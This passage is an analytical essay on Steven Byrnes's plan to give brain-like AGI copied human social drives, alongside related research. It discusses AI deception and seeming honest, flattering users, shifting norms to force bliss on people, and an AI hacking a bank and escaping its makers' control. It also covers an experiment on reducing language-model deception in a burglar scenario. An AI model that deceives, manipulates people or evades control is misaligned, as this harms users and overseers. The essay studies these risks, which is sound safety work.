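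Rearing cannot replace the drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in affectionate homes, and some of these animals later mauled people. *Endogenous alignment*, an essay that endorses Byrnes's research, similarly argues that adults can teach a one-year-old not to hit because the child already has instincts that make the teaching work. Jilk and colleagues also accepted that rearing is not enough, and wanted engineers to install the drives before anyone raised the AI.

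Byrnes agrees that upbringing matters but doubts that a human family is practical. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons, so he thinks a brain-like AI might run at 1,000 times human speed and get 20 years of experience in a week. If it also needed thousands of hours of conversation with people, those conversations would take up most of the training time, and a laboratory that skipped them would finish first. He suggests that the AI could learn mostly by watching videos of people, which engineers can speed up and label, though nobody knows whether that would work. He also expects the effects of any childhood to fade as the AI keeps learning in the outside world.

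### What engineers would have to build

Byrnes would copy two of his four proposed rewards, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leave out the other two, the pleasures of provoking enemies and of watching them suffer. In the simplest form of his circuit, R = c × a × f × p, this means fixing f, the friend-or-enemy setting, at a positive value. He doubts that this edit is safe. On his theory, the AI would register other people's feelings by briefly using the machinery for its own feelings, and removing a major emotion could upset that process. Engineers might have to keep a little spite, perhaps only during training.

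Engineers would first need to label the AI's learned concepts of human emotion, so that the reward function could respond to them. This is the symbol grounding problem again, and Byrnes considers three ways to solve it:

- **Copy the brain.** The AI has human-like emotions, and a thought assessor learns to recognise them in itself and then in others.
- **Inspect the network.** The AI watches people until it has learned what emotions are, and programmers then find and label the relevant concepts.
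- **Write the concepts by hand.** Byrnes thinks this makes little sense, because most of what "pain" means lies in its connections to faces, sounds and situations, which the AI has to learn.

Byrnes leans towards inspecting the network. All three ways would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods, but none exists and he does not know how to get one soon. Labels also create a dilemma. If they keep changing as the AI gains experience, the AI may come to want whatever sets off the labelling system, whether or not anybody is happy. If programmers freeze the labels, they may stop fitting once the AI learns new concepts or invents new technology. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but concludes that he will have to accept one.

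The AI would also have to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. A system can know what grief is and still treat a grieving person as an obstacle. Byrnes sees no alternative to copying the brain for this step. Engineers would build detectors for faces and speech, make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding, and arrange for the AI to consider what the person feels. Ordinary machine learning already produces good detectors. The brief withdrawal of attention from one's own body would be harder to reproduce, because nobody has observed it in a brain and engineers have nothing to copy.

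Finally, the thoughts would have to produce reward. Sympathy Reward could develop while the AI watches videos, but Approval Reward requires people who react to the AI itself. Byrnes imagines ordinary conversation, in which the AI solves a problem and someone says "great!" Engineers could choose whose approval counts. He gives no further detail, and he sees a serious risk in the plan as it stands. An AI that wants a particular person's approval can get it by being honest or by seeming honest. He expects it to learn to seem honest first, because people's immediate reactions depend on how it comes across.

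Byrnes's remedy builds on the idea that pride can grow from a person's own tastes. Someone might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts. Or he might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes thinks his own scrupulous honesty developed in the second way, from a strong dislike of being confused. He would therefore give an AI the same dislike alongside Approval Reward, hoping the AI would come to take pride in finding out the truth and telling people. Such an AI would study the dangers of advanced AI and explain the options, even to people who disliked the answer.

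The evidence for this remedy is one man's account of his own personality. He admits that it may appeal to him because it is familiar, and he calls the mechanism "crazy and convoluted". If he is right, though, researchers interested in safe AI should study more than social instincts, because an important part of his plan depends on a nonsocial drive concerning confusion.

### How copied drives could go wrong

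Byrnes has thought most about what would happen if engineers successfully copied the two rewards into a very powerful AI. Sympathy Reward alone would be disastrous because it produces a desire for people to feel pleasure, and the most efficient way to satisfy that desire might be to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, or to replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

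Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. In people it leads to pride, respect for other people's wishes and a desire to follow norms, and most people would be ashamed to drug a neighbour into happiness. But Byrnes worries that an AI whose sympathy made it want to maximise pleasure, and which also wanted to respect social norms, might gradually shift the norms until people accepted the heroin. He replies that an AI proud of its good conduct could also look ahead, notice the pattern and disapprove of it.

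He also argues that Sympathy Reward of some intermediate strength should do some good without crushing everything else, since an overwhelmingly strong one would make the AI force bliss on people and a vanishingly weak one would have no effect. He concedes that this argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength.

A balance of drives that is safe in the laboratory could become unsafe as the AI grows more capable, unless its aversion to disapproval grows as well. Suppose an AI's total reward is s times the pleasure it causes, plus the approval it earns. Respecting people's wishes produces 1 unit of pleasure and loses no approval, while drugging them produces 10 units of pleasure and loses 3 units of approval. The AI drugs people if 10s − 3 is greater than s, so if s is above one third. If a more capable AI can produce 100 units of pleasure by force, for the same loss of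 approval, the threshold falls to about 0.03. Real drives may not add up so neatly, but the example shows why testing a weaker system might give false reassurance.

**The wrong moral circle.** An AI might extend sympathy to too few things, and care about people as little as people care about bacteria, or to too many, and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. One reader suggested to Byrnes that human kindness may depend on similarity, in which case an AI with human instincts would be kind mainly to other AIs. Byrnes answered that dogs can be kind to people and goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs. He thinks simple detectors determine which creatures trigger sympathy, and that engineers could build detectors that made an AI find cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting. He would tune the detectors to people, and rely on people wanting animals protected.

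This reply addresses where the circle of concern starts, but gives less reason to think it would stay there. Byrnes also believes that people redraw their circles throughout life, partly according to what feels better. Someone may start caring about bees after reading about them. An AI with Sympathy Reward would have the same incentive people have to see a sufferer as hardly a person.

Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being found out and feels ashamed. If honesty generally depends on this fear of discovery, it would disappear in a far more intelligent AI that could devise lies nobody would ever detect. Worse, an AI that wanted admiration could alter people's minds until they adored it.

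Byrnes counters that people care about the judgement of those who will never find out, including Jesus and cartoon characters, yet do not try to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. He also dreads being caught in a lie even when the listener would not mind, but hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he is protecting his self-image as an honest person. He thinks such motives can survive a huge difference in power, but only if the AI develops them in the right way.

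The examples show that pride can work without an audience, but not that it can do so indefinitely. Most people who imagine the disapproval of Jesus have spent their lives among others who would also disapprove. Byrnes accepts that people often go off the rails when they are isolated or have unchecked power. He mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and in his view stayed fairly sane and humble, but Lee never had nearly as much power as the AI in this scenario. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes said he did not mean to suggest that an AGI with Approval Reward was "definitely a great plan".

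A partly correct copy of human social drives could be far worse than none. An AI with no social drives would be indifferent to human suffering, but if engineers copied the compassion circuit with the friend-or-enemy setting negative, the AI would find human suffering rewarding. Leaving out parts is dangerous too. An AI with sympathy but no drive for approval would force bliss on people, while one with a drive for approval but no sympathy would seek status without caring how people feel. A reader asked Byrnes whether publishing a reward function for social instincts might tempt a careless programmer to install only part of it.

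Byrnes replied that programmers will probably build AIs with some distorted version of human motives whatever he does, and that he would rather they had better tools. He thinks publishing would reduce the risk of extreme suffering overall, though he said the considerations are hard to quantify and reasonable people could disagree. His answer depends on his forecast about what programmers will build. If AIs built without his research would be indifferent to people, publishing incomplete results could introduce a new danger.

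### People as a model for safe AI

People already have these instincts, and they have carried out genocides. Engineers could leave out the worst drives, but that only partly solves the problem, because much human cruelty needs no drive for cruelty. Soldiers and officials have often acted cruelly out of loyalty to friends and a wish for their approval, and Approval Reward would copy those motives. An AI that took pride in following its community's norms would be only as good as those norms.

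*Alignment is social*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act for the good of others. Courts, elections and gossip all help with this. If people behave well partly because others can stop them, then an AI with human social instincts but without those checks would have only part of what makes people safe to live with.

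Byrnes argues for optimism on the grounds that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs should be able to as well, and if humans can't, the situation is hopeless anyway. But Byrnes moves too quickly from many people to one AI. Humanity might reach a good future because millions of people with mixed motives restrain one another, even though almost none of them could safely rule alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, wrote in 2018 that he would give a few particular people control over everything and expect them to hand it back. Byrnes has shown this remark to many readers and reports that some find it obvious and others find it naive.

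Even if a person is trustworthy, an AI with similar drives might not be, because it might think 1,000 times faster, copy itself and rewrite its own code. Greater intelligence doesn't seem to bring better motives either. Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, whom he regards as a thoroughly good person, with William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor and later campaigned for eugenics.

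At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said that AI developers should try to build something like a mother's instincts into their systems. He reasoned that a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts technically.

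Parental care has advantages as a model for an AI's drives. It can last for decades, it does not require the child to be powerful or useful, and neuroscientists have found some of the cells responsible for it in mice. But the instinct depends on circumstances, and even hunger can affect whether a mouse attacks pups. A devoted mother also constantly overrules her baby for its own good. Adults would not want an AI to treat them this way, especially since they would not outgrow it as children do. Byrnes thinks engineers would learn little from love that they could not learn from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, because he expects similar mechanisms to produce all three.

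The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone, argues that engineers should copy human traits selectively. It lists warfare, bias and favouritism towards kin among the traits to avoid. One of its proposals is to infer the brain's loss functions (also called cost functions) and reward functions, so that engineers could inspect them, build in the useful parts and leave out aggression, flattery and the pursuit of power. Loss functions are convenient to borrow because they describe what a system should achieve without specifying what it is made of.

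Mineault and colleagues consider three methods. Researchers can train artificial networks on different objectives and see which networks best resemble brain recordings. They can use the known link between dopamine and reinforcement learning to infer rewards. Or they can catalogue drives that evolved long ago and give them to simulated agents.

"Studying Innate Drives Before the Cortex" illustrates the benefits with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because its programmers told it to make them. The paper argues that an AI with social drives would avoid causing mass suffering, that a cautious explorer would avoid drastic, irreversible changes, and that an AI whose desires fade when satisfied, as hunger does, would lose interest in making more paperclips. This last safeguard is limited, because an AI that needs only a hundred paperclips might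 still take extreme measures to stop anyone from ever taking them.

Comparing networks with brains has the best record of the methods, but not in the brain regions that matter most here. The successes that Mineault and colleagues list come from vision, hearing, language, movement, smell, memory and planning, which all belong to Byrnes's learning subsystem. They list none from the hypothalamus or brainstem. They also note that the networks often explain only a small share of the variation in brain activity, and that regions far from sensation and movement remain hard to understand.

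### Agents that share a partner's needs

Engineers can already build crude social drives into simple programs. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether knowing that another agent is in need is enough to make an agent help it. Their first experiment was modeled on one in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two simulated agents each had an energy level that was either high or low. At every step, high energy had a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, and only food could restore it. One agent, the possessor, could eat food or pass it to its partner, while the partner could do nothing. If either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row, the run ended.

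The possessor learned by reinforcement, and its reward was the fall in a quantity called its drive, D, which measures how far its needs are from satisfied. Yoshida and Man compared agents that could see the partner's energy with agents whose own drive included the partner's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

With their numbers, D is about 0.05 for an agent with high energy and 3.0 for one with low energy, so a hungry possessor that feeds itself earns about 2.9. A coupled possessor that feeds a hungry partner earns half as much, about 1.5. An uncoupled possessor earns nothing for feeding its partner, so eating is always the better choice for it.

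Agents that held the food and could see the partner's hunger hardly ever helped if their drives were not coupled to the partner's, and their runs were as short as those of agents with no information about the partner. Agents with coupled drives kept both animals alive. Those that could not see the partner's energy passed food constantly, while those that could passed it mainly when the partner needed it.

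In a more realistic version of Yoshida and Man's task, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions and could no longer look up the partner's energy. It saw only an "expression", five numbers that a fixed formula computed from that energy. The same formula produced the possessor's own expressions, so the possessor could learn from its own energy what each expression meant and apply this to the partner. This is close to Byrnes's idea that people use the machinery for their own feelings to read the feelings of others.

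Uncoupled agents that learned to decode the expressions kept the pair alive for about 340 to 360 steps. An animal that starts at its ideal energy level and never eats lasts about 333 steps in this world, so the partners were in effect starving. Coupled agents that decoded expressions lasted about 2,150 steps, and those that also received the partner's expression or decoded state as an observation lasted 2,600 to 2,800.

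These results fit Byrnes's claim that caring needs its own source of reward. They also count against *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, an essay suggesting that an agent able to simulate people well already has a weak drive to satisfy their preferences. But this is not a fair test of that idea, because the essay concerns rich simulations of human beings and these agents had tiny networks. The design also made the positive result nearly certain, because Yoshida and Man included the partner's need in the reward that the agents learned to seek.

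The decoding step worked because both agents expressed their needs in exactly the same way, which an AI and a person would not do. More importantly, the agent with the food could change its partner's expression only by feeding it. A more capable agent that judged wellbeing from faces could find other ways to make faces look contented, and nothing in the experiment would discourage this.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar view using agents whose concern for others is set by an adjustable number. It argues that predicting other agents, planning and valuing others' welfare are separate components. An agent that models others well but has little concern for them is roughly analogous to a psychopath. Better prediction and planning magnify the effects of whatever concern the agent has, good or bad. The paper proposes letting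 the number change as the agent experiences others, so that its concern could grow. Concern could also shrink if the agent learned that it benefits from exploiting others.

### Making a model treat others as itself

The best-known attempt to bring a mechanism of empathy into language models came from AE Studio, a software company. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) builds on brain-scan findings. People who perform extreme acts of altruism show more similar brain activity when they feel distress and when they see someone else in distress, while people with psychopathic traits show less similar activity in response to their own pain and other people's. Carauleanu and colleagues reasoned that a model might deceive less if its internal activity were more similar when it processes information about itself and about others.

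Researchers tested three models in a story about a burglar. The model is in a house with Bob, who wants to steal an expensive object. The model wants the object too, and only the model knows which of two rooms contains it. When Bob asks where it is, the researchers count the model's answer as deceptive if it directs him to the room with a cheap object.

To change this behaviour, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the person. In one, the model intends to steal an object and must recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model must recommend a room to Bob. They recorded the model's activity at one layer for both sentences, then adjusted its connections to reduce the average squared difference between the two recordings. They repeated this five times for each model and tested each resulting model on 250 new versions of the story. The table gives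 the percentage of deceptive answers.

| Model | Before | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

The models lost little general ability. On a standard test of conversation, Mistral's score hardly changed, while Gemma's fell from 8.8 to 8.4 and CalmeRys's from 9.0 to 8.5. They could also still distinguish themselves from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always reported correctly where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95 per cent of the time.

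The effect spread to some other stories. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100 per cent to zero in the two larger models but did not change in Mistral. In an escape room, the larger models' rates fell below 7 per cent, while Mistral's fell only from 99 to 59 per cent.

This is a large change from a small intervention, but it may have little to do with empathy. A thief recommending a room to itself would name the one with the expensive object. If training makes the model process Bob's sentence in the same way, it will name that room to Bob as well. The test counts this as honesty, although the model may only have learned to name the room with the valuable object. Carauleanu and colleagues also found no increase in Gemma's overlap in the first kind of layer they measured, and saw the expected change only after they looked at a second kind. They did not test a model that was actively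 hiding its intentions, and all three models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

In a separate test with two simple agents, the researchers distinguished a deceptive agent from an honest one by its average overlap, with 94 per cent accuracy over 100 to 500 episodes and 100 per cent over longer runs. After they trained the deceptive agent to have more overlap, it moved much like the honest one, even though it still received a reward for leading the other agent into a trap.

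*Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method as mainly intuitive and dependent on correctly identifying which activity represents the self and which represents others. The paper offers a more formal framework inspired by simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by applying their own decision-making to the other person's situation. Byrnes's theory suggests a different concern, because overlap is only one part of his circuit and the training supplies neither the signal that marks a feeling as somebody else's nor the reward.

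### Language models

Developers train a language model to predict text that people wrote, without first giving it drives, and then adjust its behaviour with feedback from human or AI raters. The text records how compassionate people talk and act, so a model can learn to write a kind letter without any counterpart of Sympathy Reward.

*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) compared language models with people on two kinds of empathy. The models did well on tests of understanding other people's emotions but scored significantly below people on a questionnaire about sharing them. This gap matches the one Yoshida and Man built into their agents. The questionnaire result is weak evidence about what happens inside the models, though, because it relies on self-report, and a developer may have trained a model to say it has no feelings.

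Byrnes's warning about approval applies to models trained on human feedback more directly than anything else in his proposal. Raters reward answers that look good to them, so a model may learn to seem helpful and honest before it learns to be either. Carauleanu and colleagues also note that training on feedback has difficulty separating true answers from honest ones. If a developer added a sympathy reward by scoring how happy users sounded, the model could earn it by flattering them, which would be a small version of forced bliss.

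Labelled emotion concepts may be easier to obtain in a language model than in a brain-like AGI, because the model has learned about emotions from text and researchers can examine its internal activity. The "thinking of a person" signal may be harder to obtain. A real user's message and a fictional character's dialogue both reach the model as words, so innate detectors for faces and touch don't help to tell them apart. A reward for the welfare of everyone who appears in the text would extend moral concern far too widely, to fictional characters as well as real people.

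Language models also raise the possibility that engineers could build safe AI without human-like drives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives can be strange to us as long as it behaves safely whenever it has a real opportunity to do harm. By its own account, the essay leaves some problems unsolved, including an AI that obeys its rules but finds a harmful plan they permit. Byrnes faces the same problem with the AI that slowly changes society's norms. Even he writes that it would be quite surprising if the best plan for aligning an AGI were the one that imitates biology.

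## Why proponents want the cortex understood last

Even an imperfect design for social drives would help whoever writes the reward function for a brain-like AGI, which gives researchers a reason to study drives. Byrnes also hopes that they work out the drives first and the cortex's learning algorithm as long afterward as possible. His case for premise 4 compares what developers could do in each order and relies on several forecasts about how AI will develop.

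### Two orders of discovery

If researchers understand the cortex first, developers will have an algorithm that can learn almost anything. It will need a reward function, but they can write one that works without understanding human kindness. Byrnes sorts the drives they could choose into three groups. The first contains a few that are probably necessary for intelligence, such as curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to human speech. He thinks these may be easy to supply, since software can already recognise speech and a competent researcher might find the right mix within a couple of attempts. The second contains every other human drive, including the social instincts. Developers could include these only if somebody had worked out how they operate. The third contains any drive a programmer might invent.

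Byrnes puts the social instincts in the second group because people vary widely in them and still think well. Some people with psychopathic traits have little compassion, yet they understand science, language and other people, and carry out elaborate plans. He would readily call an AI with the same abilities an AGI. But there is no known example of general intelligence without any social instincts, and Byrnes acknowledges that even these people have some, since they would rather manipulate people than toys.

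Developers who cannot build the second group will turn to the third, and Byrnes expects them to reward whatever result they want. He says that a machine-learning researcher asked for an AI that increases a bank balance would put the balance in the reward function. This would work while the system was too weak to raise the balance in ways its makers had not intended. A more capable system would discover that it could also borrow money or hack into the bank's website, and it would get the same reward for stolen money as for earned money. If it understood that its makers would stop it once they noticed, it would also have a reason to escape their control. The failure would come only after the developers had seen the system succeed and learned to trust it. Rewards that sound more benign may be no safer, because nobody yet knows how to write a drive that would reliably keep a capable AGI under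 control.

Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who studies the cortex, divides the brain much as Byrnes does. But in his book *A Thousand Brains* he argues that a cortex has no goals of its own, so an AI built like one poses little danger. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to run a cortex by itself, and that somebody will supply the goals a useful AI needs.

Suppose researchers work out how innate drives such as compassion and the wish for approval arise before anyone understands the cortex. If Byrnes is right, nobody could build a powerful AI from that knowledge alone. When someone later discovers the cortex's learning algorithm, developers can adapt an existing reward function design instead of inventing one while their competitors catch up.

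This order has gaps too. Nobody can fully test a design for drives without a learner to run it on, because drives produce motives only in combination with learning. Byrnes adds that somebody also has to convince developers to use the design, since a company that wants profit could still choose the bank balance.

### Would superhuman AI follow at once?

Byrnes expects developers to have almost no time between learning how the cortex works and building something they could not control, so they could not leave the study of drives until afterwards. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that once a brain-like system did anything impressive, it would take 0 to 30 person-years of further work, and at most about two years, to reach superintelligence (an AI that outthinks people in nearly every domain). By his reading, *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes progress through language models, allows millions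 of person-years for the same step.

He reasons from the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core. Engineers who found it could add more neurons, run them faster, and make copies that share what they learn. He also guesses that training such a system would take about a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations that OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. He thinks this lower requirement, about 2 × 10²² operations, would put superintelligence within reach of tens of thousands of groups around the world.

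Byrnes's favourite precedent is AlphaZero. It learned from scratch, so most of the work went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that took little more. A commenter on the essay checked this against AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the program rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best, which fits Byrnes's view. But the strongest version used a larger network and trained for much longer. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computation, and adds that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range.

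The commenter argues more broadly that a new kind of AI would first appear in an inefficient form. Developers would run it on huge clusters of chips and combine it with language models, perhaps more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. Language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but engineers needed many years to turn it into today's systems. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) similarly predicts that a new kind of AI would most likely start wherever language models stop, and improve at the same rate.

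Byrnes replies that slow progress requires a bottleneck that would keep an impressive system short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. The commenter suggests that inefficiency could be the bottleneck, since the first such systems might need a thousand times more computing power than a brain, and engineers would close that gap only gradually.

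Neither of them has evidence from a brain-like system, because no such system exists. Byrnes's figures depend on a chain of guesses about the cortex, so they deserve less confidence than the general worry behind them. That worry would still apply if progress were slower, because laboratories have spent more than a dozen years tracing innate drives in mice, and five years' warning would be too little time to start that work in people.

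### Is the cortex easier to understand than the hypothalamus?

Byrnes wants to change the order partly because he expects researchers, by default, to understand the cortex before innate drives. In 2023 he wrote that almost all of the best researchers with a talent for algorithms were working on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum.

He also called the cortex "objectively easier" to understand. If it runs roughly one algorithm everywhere, a single discovery would explain most of it, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of unrelated circuits that researchers must work out one by one. The cell atlases fit this contrast, although counting a region's parts does not measure how hard it is to understand.

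However, Byrnes himself writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that nobody knows how the cortex works. After decades of work and billions of dollars, neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of what its layers do, and the simulations built on those theories are still toy models. Meanwhile, a smaller effort has traced hunger, loneliness and mating in mice to particular cells. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found a core algorithm, and saw no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI within five or ten years.

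Byrnes can answer that a field sometimes stalls for decades for lack of an insight that looks simple in hindsight. His example is the study of cause and effect, which he says remained confused until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave it an elegant framework. The two brain regions may therefore be hard in different ways. Understanding the hypothalamus takes a great deal of labour that produces results piece by piece, whereas understanding the cortex may take a single idea. This doesn't show that the cortex is easier, but it supports starting on drives early, because that work takes decades and the discovery about the cortex might come in any year.

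### What delay would change

In 2023 Byrnes concluded that it would be better for researchers to learn the cortex's algorithm later, because they would have more time to work on alignment, which he thought very important. The delay would also make some other kind of AI more likely to reach AGI first, and he did not know whether that would be better or worse. It would change many other things, including relations between governments, computer security, the price of chips and the risk of an engineered pandemic, but he judged that none of these was a strong reason for or against the delay.

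Byrnes's later estimates suggest that chips deserve more weight. He expects that when someone first builds an AGI, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed. Each year of delay would add more chips, so an algorithm discovered in 2045 could spread further and faster than the same algorithm discovered in 2030. The benefit of delay depends on what people do with the time. Byrnes thinks more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI safety and governance expect AI to develop smoothly from language models, so most of them would probably not spend the extra years on his problem.

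He also considered only how the timing would affect the arrival of AGI, so his list leaves out what people with epilepsy, schizophrenia or dementia might lose if scientists took longer to understand the cortex.

Neuroscientists could not guarantee a delay even if they all agreed to one, because AI researchers might invent the brain's methods without studying the brain. By 2025 Byrnes thought that the main route to AGI was through researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results online, and that even discussing how to regulate them was a waste of time. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who also rejects language models as the route to AGI, has proposed a design that overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture of the brain. If LeCun's design worked, neuroscientists would have gained no time by holding back.

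The wait for such an advance could be short. Astral Codex Ten applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. In its usual form, if T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least t more years for the next is:

P = T / (T + t)

Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind language models, nine years ago. A rule that uses only dates gives a 9/12 chance of waiting at least another three years for an equally important advance, and so a one-in-four chance that one comes sooner. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to sixteen years ago, the rule gives a one-in-four chance within about five years. Dates alone are weak evidence, but they show that people who doubt language models cannot safely count on a long wait.

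### The rival route through language models

All of this matters only if brain-like AI arrives before another kind makes it irrelevant. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to plateau before they could radically transform the world. He conceded that if they did not, they would reach superhuman AGI so soon that no other research programme, including his own, would matter.

Byrnes later restated the forecast more firmly. In *Foom & Doom 1* he wrote that language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever developers added to them. He also expected them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and never become autonomous researchers. He did not argue for the first claim there, accepted that he could be wrong, and thought the world would find out quite soon. In comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), he maintained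 that humans can do a kind of "figuring things out" that language models cannot, "not now and not ever".

The comparison with search engines is out of date. Language-model systems now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved problems that mathematicians had left open for decades. Developers built these systems without an algorithm taken from the cortex. In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, as an example of a problem that could resist great effort and still have a simple answer. Researchers proved the conjecture with AI in November 2026.

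Byrnes explains such results by arguing that language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, which he argues mainly teaches a model when to use the methods it already has. His example is a problem that requires 20 correct steps in a row. A model with a 10 per cent chance of getting each step right would solve it with probability 0.1²⁰, which in practice means never. If training raises the chance at each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), though it has not learned any new kind of step.

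Byrnes also points out that mathematicians can follow the models' proofs using concepts they already have. AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. A reader objected that human discoveries, too, mostly rearrange familiar ideas around a small new one. Byrnes answered that this describes only small steps, and that over 200 years mathematicians built whole subjects that their predecessors could not have understood without years of study.

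Byrnes may be right about how language models work but wrong about how much they will achieve. In his own example, a hopeless problem becomes solvable without anything he would call a new ability. If models can settle famous conjectures by recombining known ideas, they may also be able to automate much of AI research. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to turn the missing ability into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models could not wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and go on to colonise the galaxy. That forecast has little bearing on the next ten years, and even if it is right, language models could still transform the world in ways that make the cortex's algorithm unimportant.

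### What language models still lack

The best support for Byrnes comes from what happens to language models after training. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights, the strengths of its connections, before they release it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia, because the model loses whatever it picked up in a conversation when the conversation ends. Continual learning means improving through experience over months and years, as a new employee does. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats it as a matter of managing context, the text available to the model.

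Byrnes thinks that more context cannot solve the problem. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), he imagines training a language model on text from which someone has removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. The model then receives a linear algebra textbook and has to solve problems that go beyond it. He predicts that it would fail. A language model computes each small piece of its output in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. The textbook's later chapters depend on the earlier ones, and one pass has too few layers to work through them all in order. The weights stay the same between passes, so on each pass the model has to work through the book from the beginning again, with only its own notes to help. A student's brain, by contrast, would change over the weeks she spent reading the book.

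A reader replied that Byrnes underestimates how much notes help. A conclusion the model reaches in its last layers becomes text that its first layers process on the next pass, so by writing a chain of notes the model can reason much further than it could in one pass. With reinforcement learning, a model might learn to write explanations that suit it especially well. Byrnes responded that a note is just another page of the textbook, and that no textbook could teach the subject in one pass. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes also says the post is not an argument that language models cannot reach superintelligence.

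Another reader pointed Byrnes to a method that the company Sakana described in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a change to a language model's weights. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning, a term he reserves for systems that can keep building new ways of thinking on top of old ones. *Prosaic Continual Learning* defends a less ambitious approach and expects better notes and longer context to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also describes how Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning a saved note about apples when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored the note.

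Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Such forecasts were hard to judge because, according to *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026), existing tests could not show whether a system had absorbed new information or merely memorised it. The paper introduces ImprintBench, a test of whether a system can combine new facts with old knowledge, give up outdated beliefs and recognise what it does not know.

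Language models also seem to need far more examples than people do. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that they have become much better at learning from small amounts of data, and attributes recent gains more to wider and better training data. He had pointed out earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that laboratories were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job.

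The comparison with people may be unfair. A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that those hours come after roughly two decades of learning about the world. On this view, humans learn quickly because of what they already know, not because the brain has an algorithm that engineers lack. One person whose views the essay discusses accepted the point about driving, but replied that he was making a different argument, that AGI does not exist yet.

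These weaknesses leave room for a better learning algorithm, but it need not come from studying the cortex. The reader who defended notes also argued that AI research may require little new conceptual learning, because its main ideas are already in the training data. If so, language models could help find the missing algorithm, and restraint among neuroscientists would not have delayed it much. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and doubted it, adding that he was more concerned with what would happen after the discovery. But who makes the discovery matters to anyone deciding what to fund. Someone who sees a four-in-five chance that language models, or systems they help design, will reach AGI first should value a delay in cortex research at about a fifth of what they otherwise would.

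### What cortical research could do for safety

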